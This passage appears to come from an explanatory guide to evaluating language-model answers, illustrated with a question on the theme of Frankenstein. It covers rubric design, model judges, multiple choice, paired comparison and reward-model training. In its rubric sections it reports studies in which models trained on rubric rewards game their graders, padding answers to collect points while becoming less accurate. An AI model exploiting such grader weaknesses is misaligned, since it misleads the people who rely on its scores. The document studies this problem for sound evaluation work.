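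The evaluator can find criteria that favour one reading by again using expert-approved answers as controls, this time answers that defend the readings about ambition, care and isolation. If the answers about isolation keep losing points on the same criterion, that criterion needs rewriting. Rubrics written by language models need this kind of check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for model judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

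### Credit for mentioning a point

"The meeting on the glacier is also important here" mentions a scene but doesn't explain what it shows. A lenient judge might still give the sentence a point for citing a passage, and perhaps 3 more for explaining the passage.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often judges make such mistakes while training a model. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so some of the rewards in their training were probably undeserved.

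In 36% of the 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. The remaining 29% were loose matches, mostly answers that were only on the right topic. A criterion such as "cites two relevant passages and explains how they support the claim" can lead to the first kind of error, so it is safer to score the passages and the explanation separately.

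A stronger judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Even with the stronger judge, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those who didn't preferred the original model's. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things, and the model learned to include more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

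### Weights, and points that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to adding up the points. When each criterion earns points separately, a model can miss the one that matters and make up the loss with easy ones. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had written to check whether a response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

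The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets the whole group. They also give each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A model judge produced all these scores, so they don't show what physicians would have thought of the answers.

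For *Frankenstein*, the evaluator could group the two passages with the explanation and award all 5 points or none. An answer that only quotes two passages would then earn 0 points for them instead of 2. The disadvantage is that an answer with one passage and an excellent explanation would also earn nothing.

The fall on the physicians' criteria may not carry over to essays. When the researchers trained models on rubrics for writing and for dialogue, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models on both tasks, and almost always preferred them on the writing task.

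The weights can also decide which of two answers scores higher. Suppose one answer explains its passages well but ignores the evidence against its claim, while another addresses that evidence but doesn't explain its passages. Under the rubric above, both score 7. If explaining the passages is worth 4 points and addressing the evidence against the claim is worth 2, the first answer wins 8 to 6. Swapping those weights reverses the result, and nothing in the novel determines which weights are right. Equal weights aren't neutral either: *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor criteria can then outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria reward the same quality twice.

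Weights seem to matter much less when an evaluator averages over many questions. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, tripled the weight of one category of criteria at a time. No model moved by more than one place, and Kendall's tau with the original ranking was always at least 0.944. Gunjal and colleagues also found that weights had little effect in training. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, and one trained with them scored 37.2%. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can therefore spend less time on the weights than one who has to grade individual essays.

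### A trivial answer with full marks

An answer can meet every criterion and still say almost nothing.

> The novel shows that actions have consequences. Victor makes a creature, and the creature kills his brother. Later he destroys the companion he promised the creature, and the creature kills his best friend. Victor suffers for his own actions both times, but Justine, a servant, is hanged for a murder someone else committed, which counts against this reading.

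The answer makes a general claim, "actions have consequences," and everything it says about the plot is true. It also cites two passages, explains the connection and discusses evidence against the claim. It therefore scores 10 out of 10, the same as the answers about ambition and duty, even though its claim fits nearly every novel with a plot.

The evaluator could add a criterion that the claim must explain something about *Frankenstein* that it would not explain about most other novels. This would probably catch the answer, but the grader would have to think about other books too. Answers will also have weaknesses that nobody has thought to list, and Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison is a useful way to look for them. If readers without the rubric consistently dislike answers that score well with it, the rubric probably lacks a criterion.

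### Clearer criteria

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether rewriting the criteria that judges disagree about makes rubrics more reliable. Han and Kim divided the rubrics for three datasets into 75 small criteria and had five model judges from three companies apply them to a sample of answers. A language model then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement. The judges scored a new set of answers with both the original and the rewritten rubrics, and Han and Kim compared the results with existing human ratings. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

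They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For agreement with people, they used the measure that suited each dataset.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Conversations | +0.027 | +0.005 |

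Only the 0.069 met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance for an effect. On news summaries, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. Rewriting the same number of other, randomly chosen criteria produced slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets, though those differences could be due to chance.

With *Frankenstein*, a rewritten relevance criterion might lead all five judges to look for passages about Victor's ambition. Han and Kim never used human ratings to choose or rewrite criteria, so their results don't rule out improving a rubric by checking it against expert verdicts.

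Sample answers may help more than new wording. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave model judges extra context and three sample essays, one good, one average and one poor, and had them score each criterion in a separate request. For the organisation of one set of student essays, GPT-4o's Kendall's tau with human scores was 0.497 with separate requests alone and 0.544 with the context and samples added. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.547 to 0.529, so evaluators have to test such changes on the judge they use. For an interpretive question, the three samples should defend different readings.

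Separate requests also keep the criteria from affecting one another's verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on the same answer and criterion can change depending on which other criteria it scores at the same time.

A judge may not apply the criterion at all, so this is also worth checking. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this using criteria from HealthBench. For each criterion, a language model wrote one response that met it and one that violated it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the response the same and reversed the criterion, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Some of the test responses may have been faulty, and stronger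 judges would probably do better. An evaluator can run the same test on *Frankenstein* by deleting the explanation from the answer about duty and checking that the answer loses exactly 3 points.

### Multiple choice

A program can score multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model picked, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge. The hard part is writing the options. "Which is the theme of *Frankenstein*?" would be a bad question if the options were ambition, care, isolation and piracy, because the first three are all defensible. The evaluator can fix it by keeping care and replacing ambition and isolation with claims that the novel contradicts, such as "family loyalty keeps people safe". Care is then the only supported option, so even a reader who thinks the book is mainly about ambition can see that care is the best answer available.

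Sui and colleagues built KRISTEVA, a benchmark of 1,331 multiple-choice questions on close reading. They started with 49 student essays from three exams in a world literature course and excluded those with marks below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the literary devices and the historical or literary contexts that each student had identified, along with what the student said about them. These became the correct answers. The course instructor checked that three less reasonable options could be written for each. Another model, o1-preview, then wrote the wrong options for 1,178 of the questions, and the researchers inspected them.

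The instructor confirmed only that less reasonable options could exist, not that every option o1-preview wrote was less reasonable. Some questions didn't need new options because they reused the student's own answers. For example, one type asks which of several devices is the most significant in the passage, and the options can all be devices the student correctly found there.

Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a small sample of the questions. The table compares their percentage scores with those of Phi-4, the best of the 19 models tested.

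| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where a device occurs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| Choosing the most significant device | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Choosing the most significant context | 0.0 | 66.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| All question types | 65.4 | 74.7 | 61.5 | 69.7 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 question types. But that comparison uses the best reader's score on each type, and with so few questions, the highest of three scores is probably partly luck. The readers' weighted average over all questions was 65.6%, below Phi-4's score.

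### What an expert's error means

The three readers made very few clear mistakes, such as failing to find a metaphor in the passage. Two of them scored 0 on choosing the most significant device, but what went wrong there is much less clear, because the answer key for those questions comes from an undergraduate's essay. A doctoral student who thought another device mattered more was marked wrong, even if most critics would have agreed with the student.

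Other explanations are possible. Two of the readers found it hard to get used to the format, and the third felt short of time. The readers also came from different fields. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.644 for two readers from Classics, but 0.523 for one reader from Classics and one from English. This fits Fish's view that people who learn to read in the same way tend to agree, though three readers are far too few to establish it.

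A single percentage cannot separate these causes, so the evaluator could ask readers to mark every option they consider defensible and then choose the best one. If readers often accept the keyed answer but prefer another, the question has more than one good answer, and the evaluator should rewrite or remove the question. If they reject the keyed answer, the key may be wrong. It is fair to call a reader's choice an error only if the reader agrees, on reflection, that it doesn't fit the text.

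Clearly wrong options would avoid most of these disputes but make the questions easier. To make them harder, the evaluator has to write more plausible options, and in literature a plausible option can turn out to be another reading that the text supports.

### Multiple choice or open answers

The main argument for multiple choice is that anyone can reproduce the scores. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, make this case for their benchmark of 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. As a test, they had eight models describe some of the inconsistencies in their own words, and three model judges rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. When the judges saw the relevant part of the paper, InternVL 3.5 8B ranked sixth with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, eighth with GPT-5 and fifth with GLM 4.5V. The judges also tended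 to favour models from their own families, and GPT-5 could rate the same answer differently when it judged it again.

These inconsistencies are matters of fact, and the judges knew the correct answer. The judges would probably disagree more about how well an essay defends a theme.

But a reproducible score can still measure the wrong thing. In an early version of PRISMM-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing the paper, while random guessing would get 25%. It was using clues such as the length and phrasing of the options. Making the options equally long reduced its score to 48.1%. Selch and colleagues then rewrote every option as a form with the same fields, including a claim and the evidence against it, and the score fell to 34.0%. An evaluator can run the same check on questions about *Frankenstein* by showing a model the options without the question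 or the name of the book.

The scores also depend on layout. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images. It presented the same options in 48 formats, with labels such as "A." or "(a)", and controlled for the order of the options. On one dataset, a change of format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. This was partly because some models process an opening bracket and a letter as a single unit, so the letter never appears by itself in their input. Results are therefore reproducible only if everyone uses the same format.

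Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had the models answer freely. Kendall's tau between the multiple-choice and open-ended rankings was only 0.09 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.67 on a third. The open-ended scores came from a model judge that the researchers had not checked on every dataset, so some of the mismatch may come from the judge's errors. Results for questions about images may also not hold for questions about novels. Before using multiple choice to predict how well models write about a theme, an evaluator should have several models write full answers, have experts mark them, and compare the experts' ranking with the multiple-choice ranking.

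## Comparing answers in pairs

An evaluator who writes a rubric or a set of answer choices has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like. Pairwise comparison takes less preparation, because a reader only has to say which of two answers to the same question is better. It can also distinguish between answers that get the same rubric score. The answer that "actions have consequences" and the answer about a creator's duty both scored 10 out of 10 on the rubric for *Frankenstein*, but most readers who saw them side by side would probably choose the one about duty, even without a reference answer.

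### From handwriting to language models

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained how to turn such choices into measurements. He was interested in qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or school compositions. A person's impression of a specimen varies a little from one look to the next, and Thurstone defined his scale of quality so that one person's impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. If two specimens are close in quality, their curves overlap and the weaker one sometimes wins. The share of wins therefore indicates how far apart the typical values are. Thurstone's law is

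S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical values and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions. The number x converts the first specimen's share of wins into standard deviations on a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%. The correlation r allows for the effect of seeing two specimens together. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both, which makes r positive, while a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone thought it safe to treat r as zero for complex specimens like handwriting. If the two spreads are also equal, the law reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x, in units of that spread.

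Thurstone's first requirement was to specify the quality that people are comparing. "Which answer is better?" doesn't meet it, because one reader may choose the better argument and another the better prose. "Which answer does the novel support better?" comes closer.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model with a simpler formula. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as its main uses, and Agresti (1992) illustrates it with tasters comparing brands of chardonnay. Exam researchers in England were using paired comparisons by the 1990s, at first to check whether different exams were equally demanding. Since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena has ranked language models by its visitors' votes, and developers use the same formula to train models.

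### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each answer i a strength s_i. The chance that answer i beats answer j is

exp(s_i) ÷ (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)),

where exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Two answers of equal strength each win half the time. Turned round, the formula gives the gap in strength between two answers as the natural logarithm of the first one's wins divided by the second one's.

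Suppose that A, the answer about ambition, beats B, the answer about a creator's duty of care, in 6 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C, the answer about piracy, in 8 of 10. The gap between A and B is ln(6/4), or 0.405, and the gap between B and C is ln(8/2), or 1.386. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model adds the gaps to get 1.792 and predicts that A will win 85.7% of the time. In odds, this is 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1. Thurstone's simplest version gives 86.3%, so the choice of model hardly matters here.

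Because the model can predict missing comparisons, an evaluator doesn't have to compare every pair. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, but fewer are enough if a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other. When no set of strengths fits the results exactly, a computer finds the strengths that make the results most probable. These are the strengths at which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

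Ten comparisons per pair are too few for a confident ranking. If A and B were equally strong, A would still win at least 6 of 10 about 38% of the time.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The model places all answers on a single scale, which works only if readers broadly agree about what makes an answer better. Suppose 30 critics, in three equal groups, compare the three supported readings.

| Critics | First | Second | Third |
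|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, ambition | B, care | D, isolation |
| 10 | B, care | D, isolation | A, ambition |
| 10 | D, isolation | A, ambition | B, care |

A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats D by 20 to 10, and D beats A by 20 to 10. Each critic's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Each answer has 30 wins and 30 losses, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one. Asking 3,000 critics with the same mix of preferences would only make the wrong prediction look more precise.

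If the groups are unequal in size, the model can rank an answer above one that most critics prefer to it. With groups of 12, 9 and 9 critics, A has 33 wins, B has 30 and D has 27. The model ranks A first and D last, and predicts that A will beat D 57% of the time, although 18 of the 30 critics prefer D to A.

Thurstone thought it safe to apply his law to a group of judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. If Fish is right that critics read as members of different communities, such splits are most likely on interpretive questions. An evaluator can look for them by comparing the model's predictions with the actual results for each pair, and by fitting the model separately to critics from different schools.

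### Winners that the novel does not support

A comparison shows which answer a reader prefers, but both answers may be good or both may be bad. C would probably beat "the joy of robbing banks" because it at least mentions danger, but C would still be wrong. B is a supported reading even when A beats it.

The strengths can't show whether a reading is supported either, because they have no fixed zero. If the evaluator adds 5 to every strength, all the predicted chances stay the same, so no number on the scale marks the point where supported readings begin.

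Thurstone's method did not allow "equal" judgements, but many later ones do, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose 10 readers compare answers A and B, and 4 prefer A, 2 prefer B and 4 call them equal. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, the result is 6 to 4, and the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is 0.405 on the log scale. If the evaluator discards the ties, the result is 4 to 2 and the gap rises to 0.693, although 4 of the 10 readers saw no difference. Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability, and *Paired comparisons with ties* applies such methods to patients' comparisons of pain creams.

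Chatbot Arena has offered voters a "tie" option and a "both are bad" option. This is better than forcing a choice, but its published ranking code treated both options as ties, so two excellent answers had the same effect on the scores as two terrible ones.

For the theme question, the evaluator could ask readers whether the novel supports each answer, and only then which is better. Readers would reject C and the bank robbery on the first question and rank the remaining answers on the second. The evaluator could also include an answer that experts consider barely acceptable and see which candidates beat it. This works only if readers compare how well the novel supports the answers. Otherwise, a fluent essay on piracy might beat a clumsy but acceptable one on isolation.

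### Paired judgement in schools

In research on exams in England, Holmes, Black and Morin tested directly whether comparing answers ranks them differently from marking them (*Marking reliability studies 2017*). They took 60 student answers to each of three history questions and produced three rank orders for each set. For the first, examiners marked the answers with a mark scheme. For the second, 12 to 15 examiners per question sorted all 60 from best to worst, starting from six or seven sample answers of known quality. For the third, the same examiners compared random pairs on a screen, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to their choices.

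Ofqual described the three rank orders as very similar, with correlations between them ranging from 0.84 to 0.94. All three predicted the students' marks on a second history paper about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58.

The history questions are fairly similar to the theme question, because students had to evaluate sources, and one question asked about different interpretations of the past. But the examiners had spent a day learning what counted as a good answer, and their rank orders may have agreed because they applied the same conventions. Holmes and colleagues also cite a study of International Baccalaureate scripts in English literature, where the rank orders from comparisons and from marking correlated at only 0.54. The comparisons in that study were highly consistent with one another, so a reliable scale can still differ a good deal from the one markers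 use.

Researchers often check for judges whose choices fit the model badly, and may remove them. Holmes and colleagues removed one such judge, which raised that scale's reliability from 0.87 to 0.88. But like an excluded examiner, a judge who fits badly may just have a different standard. On the theme question, a feminist critic among 14 critics who favour the ambition reading might look like a bad judge.

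Comparing may not be what makes the method reliable. According to Holmes and colleagues, Benton and Gallacher (2018) took marks that 17 markers had given to the same English essays and turned them into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. The artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results at least as well as real comparisons did. Benton and Gallacher concluded that most of the benefit comes from combining many people's judgements.

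Making many judgements takes time. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested several methods on GCSE English essays with 15 experienced markers. In "levels-only" marking, a marker picks a broad level on two criteria instead of giving an exact mark. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's results and students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

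| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | about 19 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

When comparing pairs took about as much time as ordinary marking, the resulting scores predicted performance on the other essay about as well, but the scale was unreliable. Having three people assign only a level to each essay took similar effort and worked better than comparing pairs. Walland and Benton caution that they calculated reliability differently for pairs and for levels, and used a different sample of essays for each method. But their results suggest that an evaluator with a few expert readers should consider having each of them give every answer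 a rough grade before collecting hundreds of comparisons.

Comparisons are also harder to explain to the person who wrote the answer. A marker can show a student which criterion they lost marks on, but the Bradley–Terry model gives only a strength, so the student gets no reasons unless the judges write them down.

### AI judges of pupils' writing

Language models make large numbers of comparisons affordable. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, first had a language model mark each piece of writing separately. The model made baffling errors and often disagreed with teachers. The company then had models choose between two pieces and found that this worked much better.

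No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 UK secondary schools. The AI judges agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions. *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), by Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, puts agreement between two human judges at about 85% for creative writing.

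Most disagreements were small. Half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 disagreements involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company attributes the biggest disagreements to human error, such as a teacher who pressed the wrong button or couldn't read the handwriting. That explanation is plausible, but the company has an interest in the result.

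The agreement rate also depends on which pairs people judge. Two randomly chosen readers agree about 85% of the time if 92% of all readers prefer the same piece, but only 52% of the time if 60% do (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Pupils' essays can differ widely in quality, so many choices between them are easy. Two well-argued readings of *Frankenstein* may be much closer in quality, and an AI judge with an 83% agreement rate on schoolwork would then have little chance of reaching that rate on such pairs.

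Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that a judge could be perfectly reliable while measuring only length. They argue that their AI judges measure more than length, since the scores rise with pupils' age along the curve that earlier research would predict. They have not found a way to trick the judges, but they list resistance to tricks as work still to do, along with handling responses unlike anything in the models' training data, which could include an original reading of a novel.

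Independent evidence on AI marking is less encouraging, though it comes from marking pieces one at a time rather than comparing them. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI put work in the same degree band as human markers only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university, and was too sensitive to length and range of vocabulary. No More Marking recommends that people make 10% of the judgements, so that human judges see each piece twice. Williamson notes that Ofqual's rules for GCSEs and A levels forbid using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark.

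### Why experts choose different answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts from seven fields to compare 140 pairs of paragraph-long answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs contained a human answer and one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and others contained two human answers. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question and wrote a paragraph defending each choice.

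The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. If the experts chose each side equally often, two experts would agree on 70% of pairs at a kappa of 0.40 and about 82% at 0.65. Each of these fields had only two or three experts, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

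An answer can be more complete but harder to follow, and experts weigh these qualities differently, so Xu and colleagues do not treat the disagreement as a mistake by one of the experts. For example, when comparing answers about why men go bald on top, one expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer offered a single theory. The expert added that both answers missed genetics.

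A critic who values completeness in the same way might prefer an essay that briefly mentions ambition, care and isolation to one that argues carefully for B. Another might prefer the essay on B for its argument. Both critics could accept the same readings of the novel, so their votes would not show whether the novel supports B. Xu and colleagues recommend asking about qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately, instead of for one overall preference.

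GPT-3's win rate of 61.8% against human answers is now of historical interest because the model is long out of date, but the experts' reasons for disagreeing do not depend on which model wrote the answers.

### Order effects and current model judges

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to allow for this. One way to do so is to add a bonus h to the strength of the first answer. If A and B are equally strong and a judge picks the first answer 70% of the time, h is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. If A always comes first in these comparisons, the ordinary model, which has no h, will give A a lead of 0.847, about twice the lead it would get from winning 6 of 10 comparisons.

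The usual remedy for order bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. If A and B are equally good and A wins 70% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 50%, which is correct. But averaging makes unequal answers look closer than they are. With the same bonus for coming first, an answer that should win 80% of the time wins 90% when it comes first and 63% when it comes second, for an average of 77%. Estimating the bonus, h, as part of the model avoids this.

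*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much order can matter. Its test, LongJudgeBench, compares the verdicts of model judges with those of people on long texts, including 263 pairs of creative responses. Creative writing has no suitable reference answers, so the judges chose between the two texts without one. On average, they agreed with the human preference 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them a rubric made almost no difference.

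The table shows six of the judges working without a rubric. Its last column is an estimate that assumes the judge always picked one of the two texts. If a judge reverses its verdict on a share f of the pairs when the order of the texts changes, it is right in exactly one order on each of those pairs, so they contribute f/2 to its overall agreement. The rest comes from verdicts that stayed the same in both orders.

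| Judge | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order | Overall agreement with people | Estimated agreement on unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

Kimi reversed the fewest verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, but the verdicts it kept matched people's preferences only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek reversed most of its verdicts, but the ones it kept matched people's preferences more often than any other judge's in the table. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may therefore just have a consistent preference that people don't share. An evaluator can count reversed verdicts as ties, but still has to check the others against human choices.

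Stronger models released since these figures were measured may be better judges. A judge that disagrees with the recorded choice is also not necessarily wrong, because people's preferences in creative writing depend on style and emotional effect. Average agreement rose to 81.7% when the judges had a reference and the task was to check whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the correct answer. On that task, a judge that disagreed with the label was much more likely to be wrong.

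### What a leaderboard's voters reward

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes on which is better. The site uses the votes to estimate the strength of each model, not of each answer. Since visitors write the questions, the test is hard to memorise and reflects what people actually ask. But voters don't have to know the right answer, and someone may ask about *Frankenstein* because they haven't read it.

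The reasons Xu and colleagues collected suggest what such voters notice. They compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 from paid non-experts who had judged answers for an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. The experts chose an answer for its completeness 12 times and the non-experts 6 times. The non-experts more often chose an answer for being concise or giving specific details, and both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

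An answer about the theme could therefore win votes for being clear and specific even if it invents a scene. "Victor learns his duty while bringing the creature up" is concise and easy to follow, and only someone who knows that Victor runs away on the first night would reject it.

Voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to favour longer answers and some kinds of formatting. In 2024 its operators began to adjust for this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the gap between two answers becomes

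s_i − s_j + b × (length of i − length of j),

and the computer estimates b from the votes along with the strengths. The adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long. This removes an advantage that models gain from padding but, like any penalty for length, can also remove credit for extra evidence.

A single strength for each model also hides differences between subjects. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one in 90% of economics comparisons but only 24.4% of history comparisons. On a leaderboard with nine economics questions for every history question, GPT-3 would have won 83% of the time. That figure would have misled anyone choosing a model to write about history, and a leaderboard with few questions about literature could mislead someone choosing a model to interpret novels. Ranking models on literary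 questions alone would solve this problem, but many voters might still not have read the books.

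## Training reward models on preferences

Developers can use people's comparisons of answers to train a model, not just to rank existing models on a leaderboard. Training requires a score for every answer the model generates, which is far more answers than people can compare. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number that is meant to be higher for answers people would prefer. Using this score to train a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

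### From comparisons to a score

Each training example contains a question, the answer a reader preferred and the answer the reader rejected. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the developer calculates a loss that measures how badly the numbers fit the reader's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any gap into a probability. This probability is the Bradley–Terry chance that the preferred answer wins, so the loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the reader's choice.

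Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to A, the answer about ambition, and 0.2 to B, the answer about a creator's duty of care. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the reader preferred A and 1.17 if the reader preferred B. Training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the reward model had scored the rejected answer higher.

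The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can estimate an answer's strength only from comparisons that include that answer. A reward model estimates strength from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. But it learns from whatever features were associated with winning in its data, and it usually isn't given the novel to check an answer against.

### What happens to divided opinion

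Suppose 60% of readers prefer A to B. If d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

The average loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so the ideal gap between the two scores is d = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. An ideal reward model would therefore record the split accurately. Training pushes a real model only weakly toward this gap, because the average loss is 0.673 at the ideal gap and only 0.693 when the two scores are equal.

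The developer also has to keep all the votes. If the data contain only the majority's choice, answer A appears to win every time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

Next, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the usual goal, which is to maximise

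average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement.

The effect on A and B follows from this formula. Suppose the model can write only these two answers, and let q be the probability of A before training and p the probability afterwards. The quantity to maximise is

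p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − β × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, which gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β).

Training multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β). With more than two answers, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

The trained model's output depends heavily on β. If A and B are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B become exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), which is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives A 98% of the time, even though readers were split 60/40.

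| β | Odds of A to B | Share of answers giving A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

Setting β to 1 preserves the split but also keeps bad answers. Suppose C, the answer about piracy, loses to A in 95% of comparisons, and the model starts out equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the trained model writes C once for every 19 times it writes A. Lowering β to 0.1 eliminates C almost entirely, but it also eliminates most of B's share.

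An answer can also have a small lead even though most readers prefer another. In the earlier example with three unequal groups of critics, the Bradley–Terry model put A about 0.27 ahead of D, the answer about isolation, although most of the critics preferred D. With β at 0.1, training would turn that lead into odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of A.

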